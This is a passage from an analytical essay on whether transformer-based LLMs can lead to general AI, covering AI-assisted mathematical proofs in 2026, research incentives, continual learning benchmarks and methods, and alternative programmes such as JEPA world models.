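Research mathematics is a good test of that prediction, because nobody can train a model on the solution to an open problem. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n* pairs, where *c* is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must approach 1 even for the arrangements with the most pairs. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose reasoning model had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n* to the power 1 + *δ* pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number.

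Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation. The proof builds its points from number systems in algebraic number theory, a field with no obvious connection to plane geometry.

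*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later attempt at the same problem, using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. A harness ran 15 rounds of exploration and carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. The resulting 22-page draft used the same central approach. The researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, which may have influenced how they set up the run. Still, the result suggests that the idea did not depend on a secret training method at OpenAI.

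The Jacobian conjecture held that if a polynomial formula moves the points of a space and multiplies small volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial formula can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample that came from work with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

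The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, gives the best possible estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he discovered with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers accepted every step.

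In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes who contributed what. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right counterpart of that setting. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. An older proof of a related result relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a single point, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed a chain of length √*X* for a sum of length *X*, which Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

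Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof amazing but doubts that the result will generalise. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician and guided the work for months. He and Claude also depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that many people spent years building. Medicine and business have no equivalent. Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that proved of little use elsewhere.

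The objection about human guidance is fair for the Riemann hypothesis, but it doesn't apply to the one-shot disproof of Erdős's conjecture. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta article reporting that OpenAI also released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. The objection about checking is stronger, because all these results come from mathematics, where a proof either works or doesn't, and reinforcement learning works best with that kind of feedback. Marcus also says that, as far as he had heard, the Riemann proof introduces no new concepts. But Alpöge describes some of its ideas as "simple, new", and other mathematicians will need a readable version to settle this.

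These results refute the claim that LLM-based systems can't find new ideas, at least for ideas about how to prove something. They don't refute a narrower claim by the philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) writes that less than a week after the proof, a fellow researcher told him AI lacks genuine creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Hardly any mathematicians have either, so general AI wouldn't need to do this to match skilled people. Ord's claim is more reasonable, since choosing good questions is an ordinary part of a researcher's job.

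Byrnes's 2020 prediction now looks wrong in one respect, because a proof of this length goes far more than a couple of steps beyond familiar ideas. But a system can write intermediate results in text and code without changing its parameters, so the proof doesn't show that a transformer can permanently learn a new concept from one explanation.

### Why laboratories keep scaling

Today's methods could also persist because companies have little reason to abandon them. In his Astral Codex Ten essay applying Lindy's law to AI, Scott Alexander argues that new paradigms have been useful when an old one stopped turning computation into results efficiently. LLMs haven't reached that point, so leading laboratories won't risk a different method. If scaling does stall, Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while they try the proposals they already have, after which progress would resume from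 where it stopped.

Something like this may have happened already. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast written between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, called GPT-4.5 only subtly better than GPT-4 and said it had reportedly disappointed OpenAI. It predicted that the models up to GPT-6 would bring small improvements and "nothing paradigm-shifting". But developers then expanded the use of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had already tried in o1. By November 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) described GPT-6 as able to solve Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems with a million-dollar reward each.

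The same episode shows a limit of Alexander's argument, because OpenAI developed o1 while larger models were still bringing some gains. Laboratories seem willing to try something new early if they can add it to what they have. Their incentives discourage replacing the foundation, such as pretraining on text, much more than adding to it. Alexander's prediction of a short pause also assumes that one of the existing proposals will work. If none does, the pause could last much longer than a few months.

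Developers can also make a lot of progress without changing the architecture. Patel describes a study, done with the Princeton student Jerry Han, that compared training data and architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better architectures did, mostly because of better filtering and better synthetic text. The study looked at public datasets, so it may not reflect what the leading companies do in private.

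### The hardware lottery

In 2020, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is the best. Neural networks benefited in this way, because large ones became practical only when researchers ran them on graphics chips developed for video games.

Chips and software are now designed around the transformer, and engineers are skilled in using it, so an equally good rival would at first be slower and more expensive, and might look worse than it is. This advantage and the laboratories' incentives make it more likely that developers will keep using transformers, but neither is evidence that transformers are good enough for general AI. If they aren't, both delay general AI by keeping attention on the wrong method.

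The lottery also favours some successors over others. Models that mix linear and standard attention spread quickly, partly because they run on much the same chips. A method that needed very different hardware would spread less easily, unless it needed so little that this didn't matter. Byrnes expects such a method, and in his 2025 post he guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for LLMs in 2022. Tens of thousands of groups could then build such a system, and the big companies' investments would not hold anyone back. Byrnes bases this guess on views about how much computation the brain does, and no existing system comes close to confirming it.

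### Would someone already have found a better method?

Companies have spent billions of dollars on AI research, so perhaps a much better method would have turned up by now if there were one. How much the failure to find one proves depends on how hard it would be to find. Suppose that such a method was as likely as not to exist, and that if it did, researchers had a chance *h* of finding it in each of the 14 years since 2012. After 14 years without success, the probability that it exists is

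*P* = (1 − *h*)¹⁴ / [1 + (1 − *h*)¹⁴].

This falls to 4% if *h* is 20%, but only to 33% if *h* is 5% and to 46% if *h* is 1%, so the argument is strong only against a method that is easy to find.

Byrnes thinks that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that everyone has missed, and that it is hard to find despite being simple. He concedes that very profitable inventions rarely take years to appear once they are possible, but cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved, despite the promise of eternal fame and a million-dollar prize. He imagines an opponent replying that so hard a problem must have an extraordinarily intricate proof, and answers "Maybe! But not necessarily", since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

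The proof of November 2026 supports part of the comparison. A solution existed, and able people with good reason to look for it had missed it for 167 years. However, it is not simple. According to Torres, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. If so, nobody could have found this proof in 1970, and it is unlike wheels on suitcases. The imagined opponent has a better case now than in 2025.

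That could change again. Alpöge's intuition is that the proof "will be massively simplified, likely immediately", and a short version would support Byrnes's argument. But it would only be an example of a simple idea that people overlooked, and a proof about primes isn't evidence for or against a simple and much better way to train AI. Byrnes's strongest evidence is the human brain, which learns in a way that nobody yet understands.

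The proof also shows how badly people can misjudge how far away a discovery is. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters a week earlier had expected a resolution in about 2035, though many of them don't update their predictions often. In July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He listed long-term planning and unclear rewards among the likely obstacles. Litt was later one of the nine mathematicians who checked the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. If experts can misjudge a precisely stated problem by this much, nobody should be confident about the value of *h* for an unknown training method.

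The transformer is a more direct comparison. Patel reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argued someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen what attention could do. This suggests that an active field overlooks a good method for a couple of years rather than decades. But we can measure the delay only for methods that someone eventually found, so any average delay leaves out the methods that people are still missing.

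### If general AI comes soon

In 2022, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra described how developers could, with very little innovation in training, build AI capable of transforming science and technology. A network would learn to predict text and video, then imitate people working at computers, and then improve through reinforcement learning. Developers now use a similar sequence. Cotra also argued that the sooner such AI arrives, the more likely developers are to have built it in roughly this way, because methods will have had less time to change.

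Whether today's methods lead to general AI therefore depends partly on how soon it arrives. The Lindy's law calculation gives transformers a 90% chance of lasting one more year, but only a 39% chance of lasting until 2040. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. Someone who agrees with this estimate should expect at least one large change of method before then.

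Using this argument to support short timelines would be circular. Suppose today's methods have a 90% chance of producing general AI if it comes soon, and a 30% chance if it comes late. A forecaster who thinks it 30% likely to come soon should give today's methods a 48% chance overall (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). One who thinks it 70% likely should give them 72%. The second forecaster can't cite the 72% as a reason to expect general AI soon, because the figure is higher only because they already expected that. Independent evidence that today's methods are enough, such as success on tasks that people thought required a new paradigm, can support short timelines without this problem.

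Paul Christiano, who gave prosaic AGI a more than 10% chance in 2016, now thinks that very powerful AI could be close. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he puts the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third if developers do not slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world a decade ago. A year leaves little time for a new paradigm to appear in the usual way. But Christiano's forecast doesn't require methods to stay the same. His main short-term worry is that AI development is itself becoming automated, and he wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets.

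Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but on November 13 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. He accepts Ord's point that AI has not shown that it can ask profound questions, but replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks AI research depends on that ability even less than mathematics does, because laboratories mostly want methods that measurably work and care little about theory for its own sake.

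Patel still considers GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that is worse than people at almost everything, and says it couldn't do his video editor's job. His argument requires only that today's methods produce an excellent AI researcher, which could then help to produce general AI by other means. That possibility weakens the link Cotra drew between short timelines and familiar methods. Patel imagines as much progress in a single year as in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. If methods also changed six times as fast, the chance that transformers would last through that year would be about 60%, not 90%.

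## Is the ability to keep learning missing from current methods?

The models behind these advances lack continual learning, the ability to acquire lasting new knowledge and skills after deployment. Their parameters are the same on their ten-thousandth job as on their first, whereas an employee can learn from mistakes and, after ten years, may understand the job in ways that no manual explains. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers see the absence of continual learning as a big obstacle to general AI, if not the biggest.

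Developers can't simply leave training switched on, because a neural network stores all its knowledge in the same parameters, and changing them to fit new examples can ruin older skills. Researchers described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in small networks in 1989, and it still affects LLMs. Adding a training stage improved planning, but Steven Byrnes thinks the problem with learning is more fundamental, and that general AI will need a different learning algorithm.

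### Byrnes's argument from the brain

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, as about 100 million repeating units that all run more or less the same learning algorithm from a random start. With this one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, although evolution had shaped it for life on the African savannah. The design must also be fairly simple, because the instructions for building it fit in the genome. Dozens of theories try to explain how the cortex works, but simulations based on them can do very little. Byrnes concludes that a learning algorithm capable of general intelligence exists and that nobody has found it yet.

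The brain proves that such an algorithm is possible, but LLMs could still lead to general intelligence, since there may be more than one way to build it. The instructions for building a brain are short, as the human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, but the program that trains an LLM can be far shorter. The ability that LLMs are missing may also come from outside the cortex. Transformer compares the cortex, which learns gradually, to an artificial network, and says that LLMs lack a counterpart to the hippocampus, a small structure that stores new memories quickly without overwriting old ones. If so, developers might need to add something to LLMs rather than replace them.

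Byrnes also argues that LLMs get their power almost entirely from imitating human text. Imitation makes them useful quickly but gives them no clear way to go beyond what people already know. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created one, which an LLM trained on text without grammar would not do. Byrnes compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. Such a system would take a long time to reach human level but would pass it soon after. He guesses that getting it from useful intellectual work to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research.

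The new proofs of 2026 are evidence that current training methods can take AI beyond existing human knowledge. That knowledge may be a limit only for training by imitation alone, not for training in stages that include reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks the full sequence of stages will also fall short, but he acknowledges that he doesn't defend this premise.

| Premise | How Byrnes supports it |
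|---|---|
| An undiscovered algorithm can reach general intelligence | Argues from the cortex |
| The algorithm is fairly simple | Argues from the genome and the range of things people learn |
| Imitating text has a ceiling | Argues from examples such as the new sign language |
| LLMs will never reach superintelligence, even with reinforcement learning and better harnesses | States it as a belief that he "won't argue for here" |
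| The successor will need very little computation | Points to earlier writing without defending it |

### Can a frozen network imitate a learner?

In March 2026, Byrnes supplied part of the missing argument about LLMs. His examples of real continual learning are DQN, AlphaZero and a human brain over a lifetime. Each has a rule that permanently changes its parameters, and each can learn expert skills from scratch, including skills nobody demonstrated.

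Suppose developers train a transformer to predict each move DQN makes while learning the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. They then freeze its weights and let it play. The transformer may play much as DQN did at some stage of training. DQN would keep improving if it kept playing, but Byrnes doubts that the transformer would.

DQN improves because its update rule keeps changing its parameters. The transformer imitating it has only fixed parameters and a record of the game so far. To keep improving in the same way, it would have to work out what millions of updates would do to DQN's network. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would find DQN's learning program and run it. Training a transformer finds only the closest imitation that a transformer with fixed parameters can compute. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to get the result of a million learning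 steps is to carry them out, and a system that does this is no longer just imitating.

He applies the same reasoning to people. An LLM might imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, because its training data already cover that branch. It couldn't imitate Joe through the years he spends building up a field that nobody has written about.

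The answer depends largely on how many steps a model can take in sequence. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers, so it does 61 rounds of processing before it writes each token. Byrnes accepts that a network like this can imitate a few steps of learning from the text in its context, perhaps as much as a person learns in a minute. Generating more tokens adds more rounds to the sequence, because each new token goes back into the first layer. Over 20,000 tokens, the model could do up to 1.2 million rounds in sequence.

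Byrnes thinks that this doesn't help enough, and offers a thought experiment. Developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from an LLM's training data. After training, they put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it to solve problems that go beyond them. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. A student's brain changes over weeks of study until sentences that once looked like gibberish make sense, whereas the LLM has to interpret the books and its own notes from scratch for every token it writes. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, though nobody had run the experiment when he proposed it.

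One of several objections from readers was that a model could write explanations suited to itself, which its early layers would interpret at once, and that reinforcement learning could train it to do so. The reader who raised this agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test. The disagreement is about how much information a written note can hold. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token holds at most 17 bits, far less information than the thousands of numbers that represent it inside the network. But human mathematicians also pass on new ideas in writing, so the limit can't come from text alone, and Byrnes's point is that the human reader changes.

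Another objection is that the problem is the standard transformer, not imitation. A network with a large internal memory that it rewrites as it runs could, in principle, simulate another network's updates. Byrnes grants this but doubts that training would ever find such a solution. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Automating Continual Learning*, give some reason for optimism. They trained self-modifying networks with an objective that rewarded good performance on both old and new tasks, and the networks learned their own way to avoid forgetting. Training can therefore produce learning rules, although this result falls far short of the years of learning that Byrnes has in mind.

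Readers also cited experiments in which a transformer trained on the learning histories of other agents seemed to learn new tasks with its parameters frozen. Byrnes wasn't persuaded, and compared this to watching a friend take 20 attempts to find a video-game villain's weak point. The watcher can then win in two attempts, but hasn't learned how to discover such tricks. He suggested cutting off the training data before the other agents have finished improving, to see whether the transformer improves beyond that point. One reader thought a paper had already shown this, but withdrew the claim after rechecking its graph.

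Byrnes calls his argument narrow and warns readers not to conclude from it that LLMs are dumb or can't reach superintelligence. It applies to a network whose parameters are frozen. It doesn't rule out a system that keeps retraining an LLM on new data it collects, which he left outside the essay's scope. In the comments he went further and predicted that a closed group of LLMs could never come up with useful new concepts and train them into its own parameters, but he declined to defend the prediction.

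Results since March make it harder to believe that models can do little with new material in their context. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had to build on one another's results, and Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Neither result is equivalent to the linear algebra test, because both relied on a large body of mathematics the models already knew, and in the Riemann case the mathematician who guided the work could learn along the way.

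### Notes as a substitute for learning

Developers already work around frozen parameters by having agents write things down. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this may be enough. At the end of each job, the agent writes a few short memories, which stay in its context for every later job, and longer documentation that it can look up. In the essay's example, a model has a context of a million tokens and needs half of it for the current job. If it does ten jobs a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then, the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them.

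Current models write poor notes partly because it is hard to predict what information a fresh copy of the model will lack. The essay proposes to train this skill with reinforcement learning. One copy would write notes, later copies would receive them for similar and different tasks, and the reward would be the combined score minus a penalty for length. This would add one more training task to current methods. The essay accepts that general intelligence would still improve only with each new generation of models.

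To find out how well notes and long contexts work, researchers have to separate learning from initial ability, because a strong model can score well on every task without learning anything from the earlier ones. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice on the same sequence of tasks, once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped before every task. Their measure of learning is

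*G* = (*M* − *W*) / (*X* − *W*),

where *M* is the average reward with memory, *W* is the average with memory wiped, and *X* is the highest possible. A system that earns 40 points out of 100 with its memory wiped and 55 with it intact has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

That is about what the best system achieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average gain of 25.4% across the six kinds of task when it simply kept the whole history in its context. With a notepad instead, its gain was 18.2%. The most expensive memory system, run with GPT-5.4, gained only 8.6%. In one kind of task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels, and earns more if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the labels and formats change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

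*Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes how the agents failed. One agent forecast sales too high and lowered its forecast. After the next feedback, it decided the new forecast was too low and went back to the original figure instead of trying something in between. Another had a notepad but dismissed relevant information as belonging to a different study. These look more like failures of judgement than of storage, so better models might avoid them. The sequences were also short, mostly a few dozen tasks or fewer, which favours a system that keeps everything in its context.

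Newer models still struggle on a harder test. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks from professional work, each with five levels that build on one another. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. The scoring lowers these figures, because an agent that fails one level also fails all the later ones in that task. A 76% chance of passing each level it reached would give nearly the same score. The exam's main results don't include a run with memory wiped, so they don't measure how much the agents learned. In a typical system, feedback after a failure and a second attempt raised the score by 5.3 percentage points, but some of that gain must come from the second attempt alone.

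External feedback may matter more than the form of the notes. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) had agents write reusable instructions from experience, and found that repeated revision kept helping only when the feedback came from someone else. Agents that judged their own work stopped improving, and on open-ended tasks the instructions sometimes made their performance worse.

### Updating the parameters

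Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tried to change a model's parameters without catastrophic forgetting. In their method, one model plays two roles. The teacher sees a question and an expert's example answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer *y* to question *x*, and training reduces

*L* = E[ log *π*(*y* | *x*) − log *π*(*y* | *x*, *c*) ],

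where *c* is the example and *π* is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The loss is zero when the model answers the same way with and without the example, which means that it no longer needs to see it. In practice, the researchers got the best results by swapping the two roles in the formula.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to copy the expert's exact words, which may be quite different from what the model would write. In this method, the model trains on text it wrote itself, guided by a teacher that is nearly the same model, so its parameters need to change less. The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025 that the model had never seen.

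| Method | All details correct | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the text of the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article supplied each time | 91% | 100% |

With self-distillation, the model also learned three skills in sequence (science questions, software tool use and medicine) and kept the earlier ones, though with some forgetting. With fine-tuning, it lost each skill soon after training moved to the next. Self-distillation took about four times as long as fine-tuning. Its advantage grew with model size, from four percentage points at 7 billion parameters to seven at 14 billion. *DOPD* (2026), which uses a related method, also reports only tiny losses on earlier subjects over three stages of training.

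Self-distillation doesn't resolve Byrnes's objection. The teacher can pass on only what it understood from the example in its context, so an LLM that couldn't make sense of the linear algebra textbooks would have nothing to teach itself. A fact about an earthquake is new information, but learning it requires no new concepts. People also chose the material and decided when to train.

Self-distillation may also have trouble when facts change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one model with 8 billion parameters, and none did best on every task. Self-distillation was good at building up unrelated skills. But when it was used to learn changed facts from monthly copies of Wikipedia, its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning did better with changed facts but did badly at predicting share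 prices, where the reward is mostly noise. The researchers had altered self-distillation to use the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which pulled the student towards its old answers, so the original version might have done better.

A more ambitious approach is to build the ability to keep learning into the network. Google's Titans adds a small memory module that changes its own parameters in response to surprising input, while the main network stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning updates different layers at different speeds, so that fast ones take in new information and slow ones preserve the old. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning is not a breakthrough and probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". The largest version had only 1.3 billion parameters, and Google didn't test whether it could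 acquire new skills in realistic settings.

### What people predicted for 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, also at Anthropic, predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Dwarkesh Patel had called it a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever agreed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought developers needed no special solution, because scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

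With less than a month of 2026 left, the leading public models still run with frozen parameters, so Douglas was wrong if solving the problem means that models learn permanently as they work. The word "satisfying" allows a weaker standard, and agents that work for days and consult notes from earlier jobs come closer to meeting it. Some companies have also shortened the delay before a model learns from use. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has updated its Composer model with reinforcement learning on users' sessions as often as every five hours. Lambert was right that scaling would take frozen models much further, but a 25% gain on Asawa and colleagues' test is easy to tell apart from what a good employee learns.

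### Learning from few examples

A system can keep learning and still learn slowly. DQN and AlphaZero, two of Byrnes's examples of real continual learning, need enormous amounts of practice. LLMs can pick up a simple task from a few examples in the prompt, but they lose it when the context is cleared. People can learn quickly and retain what they learn. Asawa's definition of continual learning includes both abilities, but developers could achieve one without the other.

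LLMs learn much less efficiently than people. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night for 80 years, would read about 14 billion tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on roughly a thousand times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because people also learn from sights and sounds, and no person knows as much as an LLM. But the same weakness appears on a small scale with the disaster articles. A person who reads about an earthquake once can usually say where it happened. Training directly on the articles' text taught the model almost nothing, and fine-tuning needed a set of questions and answers about five times as long as the articles.

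Developers can partly make up for slow learning by running many copies of a model. If 10,000 copies each work for a day, they collect about 27 years of experience, and regular updates could give every copy the benefit. This works best for skills that many users need, such as programming. It helps much less with the customs of one small company, where there may be only a few examples to learn from.

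Byrnes makes a similar point about running a restaurant. He expects people who work on LLMs to collect records from many successful owners, or to build a simulated restaurant where the model can practice. A new human owner learns from running just one restaurant. If the records don't exist and nobody can build a good simulation, the LLM approach is of little use. So a method that prevented forgetting but still needed as many examples would leave much of Byrnes's argument unanswered.

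### Would it be a new paradigm?

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) sorts methods by when a system learns, where it stores what it has learned, and what drives the change. A system could change in all of these ways and still be an LLM, so the question is easier to answer using the levels set out earlier.

| Addition | Level at which the method changes |
|---|---|
| Memory files and longer contexts | None |
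| Frequent retraining on experience from use | None, though the last training stage never ends |
| Layers that update themselves, as in Titans | Transformers, on a strict definition |
| Learning from scratch without imitation, as Byrnes expects | LLMs, and possibly deep learning |

Most of the methods researchers have tested are in the first two rows. If one of them worked well enough, continual learning would resemble reasoning in 2024, when an added stage of training led to a large gain in ability. Asawa suspects that continual learning will take more than an added stage. Today's models were never meant to keep learning, and researchers may be starting from them only because so much has already been invested in them. Asawa would rather design the architecture, data and learning algorithm together, train a system to be a good learner, and let its parameters keep changing in use. Such a system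 would be trained in a new sequence of stages, but it would still be an LLM if its training began with predicting text.

Byrnes expects the successor to LLMs to be an ordinary learning program that keeps changing its parameters. It might do so by gradient descent, in which case it would still count as deep learning. His forecast of "a different paradigm" would then be right about LLMs, but not if the phrase is taken to mean the end of neural networks.

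The label also hides a change that could matter more to forecasters. A model that learned permanently on the job would have different abilities a month after release, and copies that worked in different places would become different from one another. People could no longer test a model once and assume that the results still held, even if every row in the table of levels stayed the same.

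## What would replace current methods?

Some researchers doubt that LLMs will become general AI even with continual learning, and several have left large companies to develop alternatives. They propose systems that learn to predict the physical world, learn from reward without human data, or combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The table compares these programmes with today's LLMs.

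| Programme | Architecture | Data | Objective | Learning after deployment | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's LLMs | Transformer | Text, then practice tasks | Predict the next token, then earn reward | None in the parameters | Mostly trial and error in written reasoning |
| Joint-embedding prediction | Transformer encoder and predictor | Video, then robot recordings | Predict an abstract representation | None so far | Over possible actions, before each move |
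| Generative world models | Usually transformers or diffusion models | Video and games | Predict images | None so far | Possible, but slow |
| RL from experience | Deep network | The agent's own experience | Reward | Continuous, in the proposals | Tree search in AlphaZero |
| Neurosymbolic AI | Network plus rules, programs or a graph of concepts | Text, plus structured knowledge | Varies | Symbols can change while parameters stay fixed | Often central |

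### Joint-embedding prediction

Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022. A JEPA predicts an abstract representation, which can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including those details. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a version, pretrained on over a million hours of internet video, that LeCun helped to build at Meta.

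In pretraining, an encoder *E* receives a clip with some patches missing, *x*, and turns the rest into lists of numbers. A predictor *P* then estimates how the encoder would represent the missing patches if it saw the whole clip, *y*. The loss is

*L* = ‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *Δ*) − *Ē*(*y*)‖₁,

where *Δ* marks the positions of the missing patches, *Ē* is a second copy of the encoder, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences.

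This loss has a trivial solution, called collapse. If the encoder gave the same output for every video, the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero, but the model would have learned nothing. A model that predicts words or pixels doesn't have this problem, because training doesn't change the right answers. To discourage collapse in V-JEPA 2, the researchers made the parameters of *Ē* a slowly moving average of those of *E*, and had gradient descent treat the target as fixed, so that training can't directly make the target easier to predict. Collapse is still possible, because it would still give zero loss, but it becomes unlikely. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) lists another standard remedy, which adds a penalty when the representations vary too little between examples.

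Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. This predictor also receives the arm's movements, so it learns what each action leads to. A person supplies a photograph of the goal, and a planner searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to the photograph's representation. It tries 800 random candidates, keeps the best, samples 800 more near those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out one action and plans again. Like MuZero's tree search, this search is hand-written, but the training needed no reward.

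The team tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and a box 65% of the time. The rates for Octo, a robot model trained by imitation, were 15% and 10%. However, people did part of the planning. They gave the robot three photographs in turn, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. They also tried several camera positions before settling on one that worked.

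*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) removed the intermediate photographs and gave the planner only a picture of the final state. Its predictors had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. The table shows how often the two largest models succeeded on a real arm, alongside two robot models that follow written instructions.

| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
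|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The comparison is loose because a picture and a sentence are different ways of stating a goal, and because words such as "lift" are rare in the π models' fine-tuning data. Still, RoboJEPA did worst on the longest task, where it had to work out the intermediate steps itself.

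Prediction error fell smoothly as the researchers used more computation *C*, following the curve

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *A* · *C*^(*α* − *γ* ln *C*),

where *L*₀ is the error that no amount of computation would remove, and *A*, *α* and *γ* are constants fitted to the data. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two larger ones to within about 0.001, when the errors themselves were around 0.2. The largest models are already close to *L*₀, so Zholus and colleagues expect further progress to need more varied recordings rather than more parameters alone.

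No one has yet tested JEPA at the scale of LLMs. RoboJEPA's largest training run used 9.5 × 10²² operations. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took more than 20 times as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token.

Some of RoboJEPA's failures also had a simple remedy. When a simulated arm had to reach around an obstacle, smaller models often beat larger ones. The larger models outperformed the smaller ones after the researchers used sharper images and trained them to predict ten steps in a row instead of two. As with planning in LLMs, the problem came partly from the training rather than the method.

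LeCun's full proposal, as *VJEPA* (2026) summarises it, uses a hierarchy of predictors that work at different timescales, so that one level could plan a journey while another planned the steps to the front door. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA have only one level and plan a few moves at a time. LLM agents already work for days, but these two systems provide little evidence about whether JEPA could handle plans that last months.

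### Generative world models

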